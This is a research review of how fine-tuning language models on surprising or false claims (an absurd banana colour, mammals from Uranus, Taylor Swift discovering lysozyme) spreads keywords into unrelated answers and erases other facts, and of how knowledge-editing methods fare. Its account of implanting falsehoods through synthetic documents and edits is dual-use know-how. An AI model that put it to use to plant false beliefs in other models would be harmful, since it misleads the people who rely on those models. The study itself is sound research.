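Sun and colleagues tested whether surprise causes intrusion or only accompanies it by changing how surprising the keyword was while trying to keep the content the same. They took the four texts that had caused the most intrusion for each keyword, 48 in all, although an appendix lists this experiment among those that used only four keywords. They then had Gemini rewrite the texts with more explanation before the keyword and a closely related word just ahead of it, which they call a "stepping-stone" strategy.

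One original text claims that a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewritten version first describes the banana as bright red-orange instead of the usual yellow, then adds that vermilion would be a more accurate name for the color. Because "red-orange" comes first, "vermilion" is much less surprising to the model, though the claim about bananas is just as absurd.

The rewriting made the keywords far more probable, and the intrusion score fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama. The models still learned the original text. This experiment is better evidence than the correlation because Sun and colleagues directly changed how surprising the keywords were. It also separates surprise from plausibility, at least partly, because explaining the claim in more words should have made little difference if its absurdity were the whole cause.

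The rewriting also makes the text longer, though, so the keyword is a smaller part of what the model has to learn. In the banana example, it also mentions the true answer, yellow, and presents the new colour as an exception. A model might learn from this that bananas are odd without learning anything about the colour of sand.

The near-synonym is a bigger concern, because some of the surprise has moved to "red-orange" and the intrusion score counts only "vermilion". If the model went on to describe sand as red-orange, the score would miss it. Sun and colleagues leave synonyms and related terms to future work, so some of the 75% could be intrusion that has moved to another word. Counting every colour word in the written answers would settle this with fairly little work.

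Choosing the texts with the most intrusion creates another problem. Some of them probably scored high partly by chance or through a quirk of wording, and almost any new version would then score lower. Two other kinds of rewriting that Sun and colleagues tried provide a partial check. One reworded the text and shuffled its sentences, and the other described what would follow if the claim were true, such as textbooks on colour needing revision. Both reduced intrusion less than stepping stones did. Any fall due to the choice of texts should have appeared in all three, so the extra fall probably comes from something particular to the stepping stones, whether that is the lower surprise or the near-synonym.

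The result may also apply to synthetic document fine-tuning. A 500-token document claiming that Taylor Swift discovered lysozyme would probably name her many times, and her name would no longer surprise the model much after the first mention. Most of the training on her name would then happen where the model already expects it, as in the rewritten texts. If surprise drives intrusion, long and well-explained documents should cause less of it per mention than a single blunt sentence, though 40,000 documents would still contain many first mentions.

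### Learning a text without spreading its keyword

The obvious explanation for the link is that surprising words require more learning. For each token, training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 2.3 at a probability of 1 in 10 and about 11.5 at 1 in 100,000. Memorising a surprising word means raising its probability much further, and the larger change to the weights might well affect the model's predictions in other sentences.

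Sun and colleagues tested this by comparing how the two scores grew over the first five training steps. In PaLM 2, texts that the model memorised faster also caused more intrusion, as this explanation predicts. They found no such link in Gemma or Llama, even though surprise predicted intrusion in those models too. FLAN has the same architecture as PaLM 2, yet its link was significantly different, so a model's earlier training must affect how memorising a text relates to spreading its keyword. Sun and colleagues write that the mechanism "still eludes us".

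A second experiment also suggests that the memory and the intrusion can be separated. Researchers who shrink or merge models often keep only the largest weight changes from training, because those usually hold most of what the model learned. When Sun and colleagues kept the largest 15% of changes in PaLM 2, both the memory and the intrusion remained. When they instead kept a band of medium-sized changes, intrusion fell. So they tried the reverse of the usual method, undoing the largest 8% of changes after training and keeping the rest.

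The models still remembered the text about as well, and PaLM 2 predicted Wikipedia text as well as before, but intrusion fell sharply. Undoing only the largest 4% had a mild effect. The table gives the typical fall in the intrusion score for both methods:

| Model | Stepping-stone rewriting | Undoing the largest 8% of changes |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 96% |
| Gemma, 2 billion weights | 50% | about 70% |
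| Llama, 7 billion weights | 50% | about 50% |

Some intrusion can remain even after falls this large. If training had made a keyword 100 times as probable, a 96% fall would still leave it four times as probable as before training.

It is not clear why the largest changes matter so much for intrusion and so little for memory. One possibility is that the largest changes raise the keyword's probability almost everywhere, while many smaller ones tie it to its own text. That would fit the results, but nobody has shown it. Kaplan and colleagues attribute a different kind of spread, collateral errors, to how similar the subjects' keys are rather than to how surprising the answer is.

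### Mammals from Uranus

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers complicates the role of surprise. For *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) wrote five absurd two-sentence claims. According to one, mammals come from the planet Uranus and reached Earth 79 million years ago on a space toilet. Each claim had four to six odd keywords and at least 200 phrasings. For comparison, they wrote a mundane text with the same keywords in sensible places, and a version that kept the opening of the claim and scrambled the rest.

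They inserted these texts while fine-tuning PaLM, an older Google model, mostly in its version with 8 billion weights. After as few as ten presentations of the absurd claims, the model could still supply some of the keywords 10,000 training steps later, but it forgot the mundane and jumbled versions much sooner. Absurd claims also lasted in PaLM models with 128 million to 24 billion weights.

The absurd claims caused more intrusion as well. After learning about the mammals from Uranus, the model used "79" when asked how fast mammals run, how far they travel and how much DNA they have. The mundane and jumbled texts caused significantly less intrusion. All the versions contain the number 79, so the difference can't be explained by how well known the number is.

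The mundane text fits the later results, since a keyword is less surprising in a sensible place. The jumbled text is harder to explain, because "79" must also be hard to predict in a string of scrambled words, and surprise alone should then have produced plenty of intrusion. Perhaps an absurd but grammatical sentence teaches the model that 79 is an answer to a question about mammals, whereas a jumble teaches it only that 79 occurs near some other words. This would also help explain why vermilion intruded mostly on questions about colour. However, the comparison of intrusion rests on only three test sentences, so it is weak evidence against the much larger experiment that followed. That experiment included 120 scrambled texts, and comparing them directly with grammatical sentences containing equally improbable keywords would be a better test.

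The two experiments also differ on which changes to the model hold the memory. In the 2024 paper, Sun and colleagues found that undoing the largest 20% of the changes caused by training on an absurd claim completely erased the memory of it. In the later paper, undoing the largest 8% left the memory largely intact. The results need not conflict, because the models, the texts and the amount of training all differed. But they suggest that the 8% figure may not carry over to other models, and that undoing too many changes will erase the implanted fact along with its intrusion into unrelated questions.

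### Leaks from the prompt

Words in a prompt can also intrude on the answer, without any training. In one form of this, called semantic leakage, an irrelevant idea in the prompt draws the answer towards related ideas. If a prompt mentions that a man likes yellow and then asks for his job, a model may answer that he is a school bus driver.

A model might use the idea only to make its description of the man coherent. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this by giving the idea to somebody else. For instance, they told a model that Henry likes koalas and then asked for Michael's favourite food. They used 246 such ideas and nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 3 to 8 billion weights. For each prompt, they checked whether the answer was closer in meaning to the idea than the model's answer to the same question without it.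 By chance this would happen half the time. It happened more than half the time in every model, and in four of the nine it happened more often when the idea belonged to another person than when it belonged to the same one.

The same models predicted that an unspecified person was female 14.2% of the time after a neutral sentence, and 34.8% of the time after one in which the person merely encountered something stereotypically female, such as by walking past a cosmetics shop. Leakage evidently does not require a claim about the person. Vermilion likewise spread from joy to sand without a claim about sand.

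Chen and colleagues' measure of leakage counts any answer that moves closer in meaning to the idea, while the intrusion score counts only the keyword itself. Their measure would therefore count red-orange sand. But it counts a slight shift in meaning as much as a large one, so it measures how often leakage occurs, not how strong it is. They also did not compare surprising ideas with expected ones, or famous ideas with obscure ones.

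To compare surprising and expected words in prompts, Sun and colleagues gave the smaller PaLM 2 model each of their 1,320 texts, followed by the test openings. The link between surprise and intrusion was much weaker than after training, though somewhat visible for a few keywords, such as "electrician". So a surprising word in a prompt may not spread the way it does after training.

The wording of their prompt could account for some of this. They introduce every text, even the true ones, as "a very strange new story" and then ask the model to draw strange consequences. This may make the model more likely to reuse any keyword, expected or not, which would reduce the difference between the texts. Fouilhé and colleagues found that changing the template could switch a model from relying more on its own memory to relying more on the prompt, so a result from a single template may not hold with another.

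### Surprise and forgetting in later work

The models in these intrusion experiments are small by the standards of late 2026, and the results may not hold for much larger ones. For instance, the frequency effect that Yu and colleagues found in small models disappeared in some larger Qwen3 models. More recent work on surprising tokens is mostly about what a model forgets, which is closer to collateral error than to intrusion.

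*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) divides surprising tokens into two groups. In the first, which the paper calls "confident conflicts", a token gets a low probability because the model is confident of a different one. After "The capital of France is", for example, "Lyon" is improbable because nearly all the probability is on "Paris". In the second group, the model has no firm expectation. After "The technician who washed Fleming's glassware was", it spreads its probability over thousands of names, so "Edith" is improbable even though the model doesn't strongly favor another name.

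Tokens that a model finds improbable while confidently expecting a different one are common in ordinary fine-tuning data but rare in text that the model writes itself. In a pilot experiment, the researchers excluded from training the tokens that were in the lowest 15% for both probability and the model's uncertainty. Forgetting on their benchmarks almost disappeared. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) describes related work from 2025, in which models forgot less after fine-tuning on machine-written answers than on reference answers, apparently because the machine-written ones contained fewer improbable tokens.

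Leaving surprising tokens out of training would not work for implanting a falsehood, because the surprising token is usually the falsehood. A model that skips "Lyon" never learns the false capital. The stepping-stone method instead makes the token less surprising and then trains the model on it.

The distinction could still matter for intrusion. If "Lyon" and "Edith" were equally improbable in their sentences, the keyword's probability alone would predict that they spread equally far. But if contradicting a confident answer causes intrusion, "Lyon" should spread further. Sun and colleagues found that the model's uncertainty at each keyword predicted intrusion less well than the keyword's probability did. However, they treated the two as separate predictors and did not report whether an improbable word spreads further when the model was confident of another answer.

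## Does the new answer or the subject's name decide which other facts are disturbed?

Kaplan and colleagues found that when a model learns many new facts at once, how much it forgets depends largely on the names of the subjects and little on the kind of answer. This result concerns collateral errors, not intrusion, and is compatible with the finding that surprising answers intrude more. In a simple model of memory, the answer determines how strong the disturbance is, and the similarity between subjects determines which other facts it affects.

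### New facts push out old ones

Kaplan and colleagues first reproduced an earlier finding that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts makes a model worse at familiar ones. They asked the model each question 20 times, preceded by different worked examples, and counted a fact as known if the model was right every time and unknown if it was never right. They then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on other known facts.

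Accuracy on those other facts rose to 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed at about 96% when training used only known facts. Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion weights lost 11 to 12 points.

Several explanations are possible. The model may have learned to give an answer even when it doesn't know one. It may have run out of room to store facts. Or the new facts may have disturbed old facts about similar subjects.

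### Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee

To find out which explanation was right, Kaplan and colleagues invented places. They made some of the names by cutting real place names into tokens and recombining them, so that Bergamo and Pasadena gave "Bergadena". Other names were random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They then assigned each place to a real country at random, using each country about equally often, and trained the model on between 1,000 and a million of these facts.

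The model learned every new fact in both conditions. With a million name-like places, its accuracy on the known facts fell 39 points from its peak. With codes, accuracy fell by 0 to 4 points at every scale.

Neither of the first two explanations accounts for the difference, because a million codes should also take up room in the model, and they give it just as much practice at answering. But all the codes start with the same prefix, so the model may have learned to treat them as a separate kind of question.

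A second test reduces that concern. The researchers replaced one or two tokens in each name-like place with tokens like those in the codes, which gave four levels of resemblance to real names. Before any training, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of each group were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means two representations point in the same direction. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind.

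| Subjects of the new facts | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like places | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The measured similarity predicts the order of the four groups from least to most forgetting, but not how much forgetting occurs in each. From the first row to the last, similarity rises by about 60%, while forgetting rises almost fivefold.

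### Changing the answers

In a further experiment with a million facts, Kaplan and colleagues varied the answers as well as the subjects. The answers were real countries, invented countries with name-like names, or codes. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost on known facts. (It gives 38 points for the condition that the paper elsewhere puts at 39.)

| Subjects | Real countries | Invented country names | Codes as countries |
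|---|---|---|---|
| Name-like places | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Random codes | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Changing the subjects made a difference of at least 34 points, and changing the answers at most 3. A code is surely a much more surprising answer than "Greece" to a question about a country, so this is some evidence that surprise has little effect on collateral errors when a model learns a large number of facts.

The experiment did not test the effect of fame, though, because the researchers put all the real countries in one group and did not compare famous ones like France with obscure ones like Kiribati. They also spread the training over many answers, whereas somebody who implants one falsehood trains the model on the same answer repeatedly. They counted how many old answers the model lost but did not report what it said instead. If the model moved Milan to Greece, that could be an intrusion as well as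 a collateral error, but the table would look the same if it had moved Milan to a random country.

The subjects were also invented, so the training in every condition added facts without overwriting any. A falsehood about who discovered lysozyme, by contrast, has to displace the model's existing answer, Fleming.

### Why similar subjects would interfere

Kaplan and colleagues explain their results with a simplified memory that extends the idea of a weight matrix W as a lookup table. Each subject x has a key k_x, and each possible answer y has a list of numbers u_y, which I will call its direction.

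 The model's score for answer y to a question about x is

s_y(x) = u_y · W k_x

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The model gives the answer with the highest score. To store a fact, training adds to W a small matrix that turns the subject's key into the answer's direction.

Fine-tuning writes new facts into the same W. Suppose the model trains on a new fact with subject j and answer a. Each training step raises the score of a in proportion to 1 − p_a, where p_a is the answer's current probability, and lowers the score of every other answer in proportion to that answer's probability. A step of size η therefore changes W by

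ΔW = η (u_a − ū) k_jᵀ

where ū is the average of all the answer directions, weighted by their current probabilities. For an old subject h, the score of answer y changes by u_y · ΔW k_h. Because k_jᵀ k_h is a single number, this change splits into two factors:

change in s_y(h) = [η u_y · (u_a − ū)] × [k_j · k_h]

The first factor depends on the answers and the probabilities the model assigns to them. The second is the key overlap. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of "Greece" also rises for Milan, in proportion to the key overlap between Bergadena and Milan. If a code replaces the name Bergadena, the training signal towards "Greece" is just as strong, but the score rises less for Milan because the overlap is smaller. The model gets Milan's country wrong once the score of "Greece" exceeds the score of "Italy".

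If the answer directions all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the push towards a in one step is η(1 − p_a) times the overlap. This is 0.9η times the overlap for an answer that starts at 10%, and almost η times the overlap for one that starts at 0.001%. The first push is therefore only slightly larger for a surprising answer, but the push lasts for more steps, because 1 − p_a stays close to 1 until the model has learned a good part of the fact.

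With many new facts, the pushes go towards many different answers and partly cancel. Their combined effect behaves like a random walk, and Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance of forgetting as

Pr(forget h) ≈ g( m ÷ (η √(S/d)) )

Here m is the correct answer's lead over its closest rival before training, S is the sum of the squared overlaps between h and all the new subjects, and d is the number of entries in a key. The function g falls as its input rises. S grows with both the number of new facts and the similarity of their subjects to h, so a million name-like places do much more damage than a thousand, while codes add to S only slowly.

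The formula also predicts that a model loses weakly held facts first, since their lead m is small. This agrees with the paper's finding that facts the model had answered correctly with only some prompts lost about 21 points, compared with 13 for facts it had always answered correctly.

The experiments violate two of the derivation's assumptions. The derivation keeps the keys fixed, but the internal representations of old subjects moved during training, by about 11% with name-like places and 5% with codes. It also assumes that every new fact has a different answer, but a million invented places have to share the world's countries. Kaplan and colleagues therefore use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting.

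Other work gives the general idea some support. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), a toy memory of this kind behaved much like a language model during fine-tuning. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a change to a few examples must also change a model's output elsewhere. Their lower limit on that change in output grows with a measure of overlap between the directions in which training moves the weights and the directions that affect other inputs. In their tests on linear and simple non-linear models, how similar two inputs looked did not predict spillover. They did not test language models.

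### A surprising answer on a neighbouring question

The formula suggests a way to put surprise and overlap into one calculation. What follows is a simplification, not a finding. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If training moves only the target answer's score, its log-odds change by the same amount as its score, so for keys of length 1:

change in log-odds on the neighbouring question = overlap × change in log-odds on the trained question

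Suppose training lifts the target answer to 90% and the overlap is 0.2. If the answer started at 10%, its odds on the trained question grow 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1. Its odds on the neighbouring question grow by a factor of 81 to the power 0.2, or about 2.4-fold. If the answer started at 0.001%, its odds grow about 900,000-fold on the trained question and about 15.5-fold on the neighbouring question.

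| Probability on the trained question before training | Growth in odds on the neighbour | An answer at 5% on the neighbour reaches | An answer at 0.001% on the neighbour reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 times | 11% | 0.002% |
| 0.001% | 15.5 times | 45% | 0.016% |

How surprising the target answer is determines how strongly training pushes the model towards it, and the answer's prior strength on the neighbouring question determines whether that push changes what the model says. Suppose the correct answer to the neighbouring question had a probability of 60% before training, and the answers other than the target keep their relative shares. If the target rises to 11%, the correct answer falls only to 56%, and the model still gives it. If the target rises to 45%, the correct answer falls to 35%, and the model gives the target instead.

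A model learning that bananas are purple could be an example of the second case. "Purple" is a very improbable colour for a banana but a fairly good guess for an evening sky. Taylor Swift belongs in the last column. After the model learns that she discovered lysozyme, the probability it assigns to her as the discoverer of pepsin might rise 15-fold without anyone noticing.

These numbers depend heavily on the overlap. At an overlap of 0.8, a surprising answer that started at 0.001% on both questions would reach 37% on the neighbour. A high overlap might be why vermilion turned up as the colour of sand in the experiments by Sun and colleagues, since two questions about colour probably have similar keys.

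The calculation only partly fits those experiments. It predicts that intrusion grows steadily with surprise, but the experiments showed an apparent threshold at a probability of about 1 in 1,000. It also implies that a text that takes more learning should spread its keyword further, but the experiments showed no link between memorisation and intrusion in Gemma or Llama.

Not every target answer reaches 90%, either. In *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) applied four editing methods to three GPT models, using 2,000 false statements from CounterFact for each model. In all 12 combinations of method and model, target answers that were less probable before the edit also tended to be less probable after it, though the correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.64. If a surprising answer reaches only 50%, its odds on the neighbour grow 10 times instead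 of 15.5 times, and an answer that started at 5% on the neighbour rises to 34%. The surprising answer still spreads further than the expected one, but by a smaller margin.

A small change in a model's scores can change its answer. Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, corrected a mistake that Google's FLAN-T5 had made on a question about research methods. Afterwards, the model wrongly said that two questions about losing weight quickly were not duplicates. On the research question, the correction had lowered the scores of "not" and "duplicates" by 3.38 and 3.78, although neither word had any chance of being the answer there. On the question about losing weight, the same scores fell by only 0.26 and 0.40, but this moved "duplicates" from 0.07 ahead of "not" to 0.07 behind it.

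About 8% of the change carried over for one word and 11% for the other, so using a single overlap for the whole question is only approximate. Jin and Ren based a simplified forecast on the idea that score changes carry over in proportion to similarity. It was fairly good at predicting which answers BART, another language model, would lose, but it failed for T5. The calculation also assumes that overlap stays constant during training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a related measure of similarity between examples stayed relatively stable, and illustrates this with a network that recognizes handwritten digits.

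### When the new answers are alike

Kaplan and colleagues' pushes partly cancelled because the new answers were spread over many countries. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, studied new answers that have something in common. They trained a small model from scratch on the biographies of 4,000 fictional people, with facts such as birthplace and employer. They split the people into two groups of 2,000 and the possible answers to each question into two halves, one for each group. Then they fine-tuned the model on 500 new people.

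When the new people's answers came from both halves, the model forgot facts about both old groups slowly and steadily. When all the new answers came from the second half, it mostly kept the old facts with answers from that half. Its accuracy on old facts with answers from the first half collapsed before it had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then declined slowly. The subjects were the same kind of people in both cases, so the difference came from the answers.

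Their explanation also relies on overlapping keys. All questions about birthplace have similar wording, so their keys share a common part. If every new answer lies in the same half, the new facts all push that common part in the same direction, which moves every old fact about birthplace towards the new half. The new answers then score higher than the old answers from the first half, though the model still stores the old facts. When Palit and colleagues subtracted this common movement from the model's scores, the collapse disappeared and the slow decline remained.

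The model recovers because a step called normalisation keeps the overall size of an internal representation fixed, so the part that identifies an individual fact shrinks as the common part grows. The common part's growth helps at first, but it becomes a hindrance once the model has learned the individual new facts, and training then reverses it.

Palit and colleagues found the same collapse in OLMo 2, a language model with 1 billion weights trained on ordinary text. They tracked 422 facts that the model already knew while teaching it new facts with different answers. Accuracy on the old facts collapsed and then recovered when the new facts gave invented people random employers, birthplaces and so on, but it never recovered when the new facts were about real products and their makers. They suggest that the kind of product is a clue to its maker, so the common movement stays useful and training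 never reverses it. They tested only one pretrained model and did not repeat the comparison between concentrated and spread-out answers in it.

When a fact's correct answer is not among the answers in the training set, a fine-tuned model may give one that is, as an earlier experiment shows. Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran (2023), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models*, fine-tuned T5, a Google model with 11 billion weights, on 30,000 facts, then tested it on facts whose answers never appeared as answers in the training set. Before fine-tuning, it had correctly named 63 people's birthplaces. Afterwards, it got 60 of those wrong, and 59 of these collateral errors were also intrusions, meaning that the new answer came from the training set.

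Implanting a single falsehood is the extreme case of concentrated answers, because every training example pushes the model towards the same name. The kind of answer may therefore matter much more than it did among Kaplan and colleagues' million facts. However, neither of these experiments tested a single falsehood, and mixing in neutral facts, as Zhang and colleagues do, should weaken this push.

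### Preventing the damage

Kaplan and colleagues also found a way to teach a model new facts with little forgetting. In self-distillation, a frozen copy of the model acts as a teacher for the version in training. They made the copy after one pass through the known facts, when the model had learned the question format but none of the unknown facts. Training then minimises

ordinary penalty + λ × (difference from the teacher's probabilities)

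where λ sets how much the second part counts. The model can change an answer only if the gain outweighs the cost of departing from the teacher.

Self-distillation reduced forgetting from about 15 points to 2. The model still learned 93% of the unknown facts, compared with 95% in ordinary fine-tuning. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally, the loss of known facts fell from 7.4 points to 1.7.

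Keeping the weights close to their earlier values did not work nearly as well. In the test with 10,000 invented places, a penalty on changes to the weights left forgetting near 10 points, about the same as with ordinary training. Awasthi and colleagues similarly prove that, in their setting, keeping changes to the weights small is not enough to prevent spillover. In the simplified memory, this kind of penalty limits the size of a change but not which old subjects it affects.

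Kaplan and colleagues also got nearly the full benefit by matching the teacher's probabilities for only the 76 most probable tokens at each position, which together held over 90% of the probability. Matching them for 76 random tokens had no effect. This fits the worked example, in which an answer becomes the model's answer to a neighbouring question only if it was already a serious candidate there.

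Self-distillation may work less well for implanting a falsehood that contradicts a fact the model has already learned. The teacher would still assign "Fleming" a high probability as the discoverer of lysozyme, so the penalty would make the new answer itself harder to learn. For the unknown facts in these experiments, the model had no correct answer for the penalty to preserve.

### Famous and obscure answers

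No published experiment seems to implant famous and obscure answers to the same questions, keep their surprise equal, and measure how far each spreads. Judging by the simple memory, fame could still matter when surprise is equal. "London" is a reasonable guess for many questions about places, while "Palikir" is reasonable for hardly any. If a model found both equally improbable in the training sentence, the same push should make "London" the answer to more neighbouring questions than "Palikir".

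The closest thing to a direct test suggests the opposite. In another part of their study, Kazemi and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on true facts chosen so that, within each type of question, every answer appeared equally often. They compared ten common places, such as London and Tokyo, with ten rare ones, such as Tirana and Boise. After fine-tuning, the model named the rare places about six times as often as before, and the common ones almost a third less often. In one case, the model correctly said before fine-tuning that Marat Makhmutov was born in Moscow, but afterwards said Baku, although it had seen both cities equally often during fine-tuning.

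Many of the extra rare answers were wrong. Answers naming a rare place were right 48% of the time before fine-tuning but only 14% of the time afterwards. Combined with the sixfold increase in such answers, this implies that wrong ones became roughly ten times as common.

Kazemi and colleagues call this "frequency shock", and attribute it to the mismatch between how often an answer appears in fine-tuning and how often the model predicts it. They also fine-tuned the model on a set in which answers appeared with roughly natural frequencies. Of the 115 birthplaces the model originally got right, it got 26 wrong after this training, compared with 58 after training on the equalised set. Although the two sets contained different facts, the gap is large.

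The result does not show that rare names spread further because they are rare. Rare places are usually also more surprising answers, so they would get a larger total push in the simple memory. The model also learns from the equalised training set that Tirana is as common an answer as London, which it would not learn from one falsehood about Tirana. A sixfold increase from a low starting point can also add fewer answers than the common places lose.

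Studies of knowledge editing address this question less directly. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) examines popularity through the subject's page views, the subject's links to other entities, and how closely the subject and the answer are connected, but does not measure the answer's own frequency. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) measures intrusion directly, using multi-step reasoning questions about an edited fact to which the target answer is usually not a possible reply. In GPT-J, the target answer's average probability on these questions rose from 0.27% to 41% after edits with ROME, Meng and colleagues' method. Such a large increase is to be expected if questions about the same subject have nearly the same key, but the reported averages combine famous and obscure target answers.

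Fame may also affect how long an implanted answer lasts. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) examines individual cases in which later fine-tuning removed an edit, and reports that these edits tended to involve rarer terms. The model did not always return to its original answer. In one case, an edit had replaced "Paris" with "Philadelphia", and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". The paper describes this as falling back on a more frequent word of the same kind, but bases that description on examples rather than a count.

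## Does a model draw more consequences from a falsehood about well-known entities?

No published experiment seems to compare how many warranted consequences a model draws from matched falsehoods about famous and obscure entities, so the evidence is indirect. A famous target answer probably helps the model draw consequences, because it knows more facts about that answer. A famous subject may make some consequences harder to draw, but that result comes from old models and from sets of questions that differ in more than fame.

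### What should change when Messi changes clubs

The standard test of warranted consequences is RippleEdits, which Cohen and colleagues published in 2023. Their opening example moves the footballer Lionel Messi from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. His league and country of residence should probably change as well, but his birthplace should not. They sort the test questions by six criteria, illustrated here with invented questions about the transfer:

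| Criterion | Question after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who plays for Inter Miami? | Messi, among others |
| Compositionality I | In which state is Messi's club based? | Florida |
| Compositionality II | Which club does Argentina's captain at the 2022 World Cup play for? | Inter Miami |
| Subject aliasing | Which club does Leo Messi play for? | Inter Miami |
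| Preservation | Which team other than Inter Miami does Messi play for? | Argentina |
| Relation specificity | Where was Messi born? | Rosario |

The last two criteria check that other facts stay the same. Of the other four, subject aliasing hardly tests a consequence, because it only repeats the edit using another name for the subject. In both subject aliasing and compositionality II, the right answer is the edit's target answer, so a model that had merely become more likely to say "Inter Miami" could pass by intrusion. Compositionality I is a better test, because the model must give an answer that the edit did not contain.

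Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) found in *PropMEND* that the edit already contains the answer to 31.9% of the questions in their test sample from the benchmark. They split the questions about consequences by whether the answer appears in the edit, and edited a Llama model with 1 billion weights. Before any edit, the model correctly answered 11.6% of the questions whose answers appear in the edit and 9.2% of the others. Further training on the edit raised the first figure to 76.0% but lowered the second to 7.8%. The best existing editing method reached only 12.7% on questions whose answers don't appear in the edit.

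Their own method trains a second network to adjust each weight change so that the edited model can answer follow-up questions. It reached 22.4%, the same as putting the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights.

### Famous subjects with ordinary answers

RippleEdits has three sets of edits. The recent set has 2,000 true facts recently added to Wikidata, a public database of facts. The random set has 1,000 falsehoods about subjects with few to many Wikidata entries, and the popular set has 1,000 falsehoods about subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. The average subject in the popular set gets about 7,400 page views a day, over a hundred times as many as the average subject in the random set.

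The target answers in the popular set are not especially famous. For both sets of falsehoods, Cohen and colleagues took the new answer from the answers to the same kind of question about other subjects. In one of their examples, Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina, a 16th-century Italian noblewoman, replaces Melinda as Bill Gates's wife. On average, the answers in the popular set have slightly fewer page views than those in the random set, though they do not specify whether this figure is for the new answers or the old ones. The popular set can therefore be used to test the effect of a famous subject, but not that of a famous target answer.

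Cohen and colleagues expect edits to popular entities to have more consequences, because those entities take part in more facts. Moving Rome from Italy to France, for instance, would also change the country of the Colosseum and the language that Romans speak. That is a claim about how many facts ought to change, not about how many the model actually changes. (Zhang and colleagues report that updates to popular facts generally cause more collateral errors, but those are changes that should not happen.)

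The benchmark's question counts barely support the claim. It averages 12.6 questions about consequences for each popular edit and 13.4 for each random one, not counting aliases. These counts cover only 54 kinds of relation and stop two steps from the edit, so they could leave out many of the consequences of moving a place like Rome.

Famous target answers seem to have more consequences, at least in Wikidata. Compositionality I questions come from the facts that Wikidata lists about the new answer. The recent set, whose answers are by far the most famous, has 11.7 of these questions per edit, compared with 4.7 in the random set and 6.1 in the popular set.

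### How the models did on each set

Cohen and colleagues tested five models, from GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) to GPT-3 (175 billion). They used three methods to change the weights: ROME, MEMIT (which extends ROME to many facts at once), and MEND (which trains a second network to produce the edits). They also tried putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that".

The clearest difference between the random and popular sets was in logical generalization. The table gives the percentage of these questions that models answered correctly:

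| Model and method | Random set | Popular set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME | 53.8 | 5.5 |
| LLaMA, ROME | 54.3 | 22.0 |
| LLaMA, fact in the prompt | 71.1 | 57.2 |
| GPT-3, fact in the prompt | 69.0 | 31.0 |

Cohen and colleagues suggest that these changes are harder for popular subjects because so many related facts have to change. Another possible reason is that the model has stored some of those facts separately. Its training data may have stated many times that Messi plays in the French league, so the model can repeat this without first retrieving his club. For an obscure player, it would have to infer the league from the club, so changing the club would change the league too.

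The gap also appears when the fact is only in the prompt, so it can't be due entirely to how a weight edit spreads. Similarly, Yu and colleagues found that models ignored a false capital in the prompt more often when the country appeared frequently in training text.

But old answers make up only a minority of the failures. Cohen and colleagues read 200 wrong answers for each of several combinations of model and method. After edits with ROME, only 20.5–27% of the wrong answers repeated the old answer. In the rest, the model avoided answering or gave a different wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues do not break these percentages down by set, so old answers could still be more common for popular subjects.

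The comparison is less reliable because of how they selected questions. They scored only edits that had worked, and only questions for which the model already had the necessary facts. For GPT-J, this kept 76% of the questions in the popular set and 34% in the random set. The questions kept in the random set may be unusually easy. The sets also contain different mixes of relations, and inferring someone's siblings from a new mother may be harder than inferring a city's country.

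Results on the recent set are another reason for caution, because they show that something other than the subject's fame can produce a low score. Subjects in the recent set get about 190 page views a day, far fewer than those in the popular set, yet GPT-3 scored only 33.3% on logical generalization there, almost as low as its 31.0% on the popular set.

Compositionality scores are not consistently lower for popular subjects. With the fact in the prompt, GPT-3's score on compositionality I rose from 83.3% in the random set to 86.1% in the popular set, but its score on compositionality II fell from 89.7% to 65.6%.

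### Newer tests of the popular set

Since 2023, researchers have mostly tried to improve the editing methods rather than find out whether fame matters. *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also used MQuAKE, a test whose questions take two to four steps. For example, if an edit changes the author of the novel *Misery* from Stephen King to Richard Dawkins, the author's citizenship should change from American to British. On the falsehoods in MQuAKE, GPT-J answered 18.1% of the questions correctly after edits with ROME and 12.3% after edits with MEMIT. When the prompt contained the new fact and five worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, it answered 81.7% correctly. An edited model can therefore fail to draw a consequence even when it has the other facts it needs. The scores do not separate famous answers from obscure ones.

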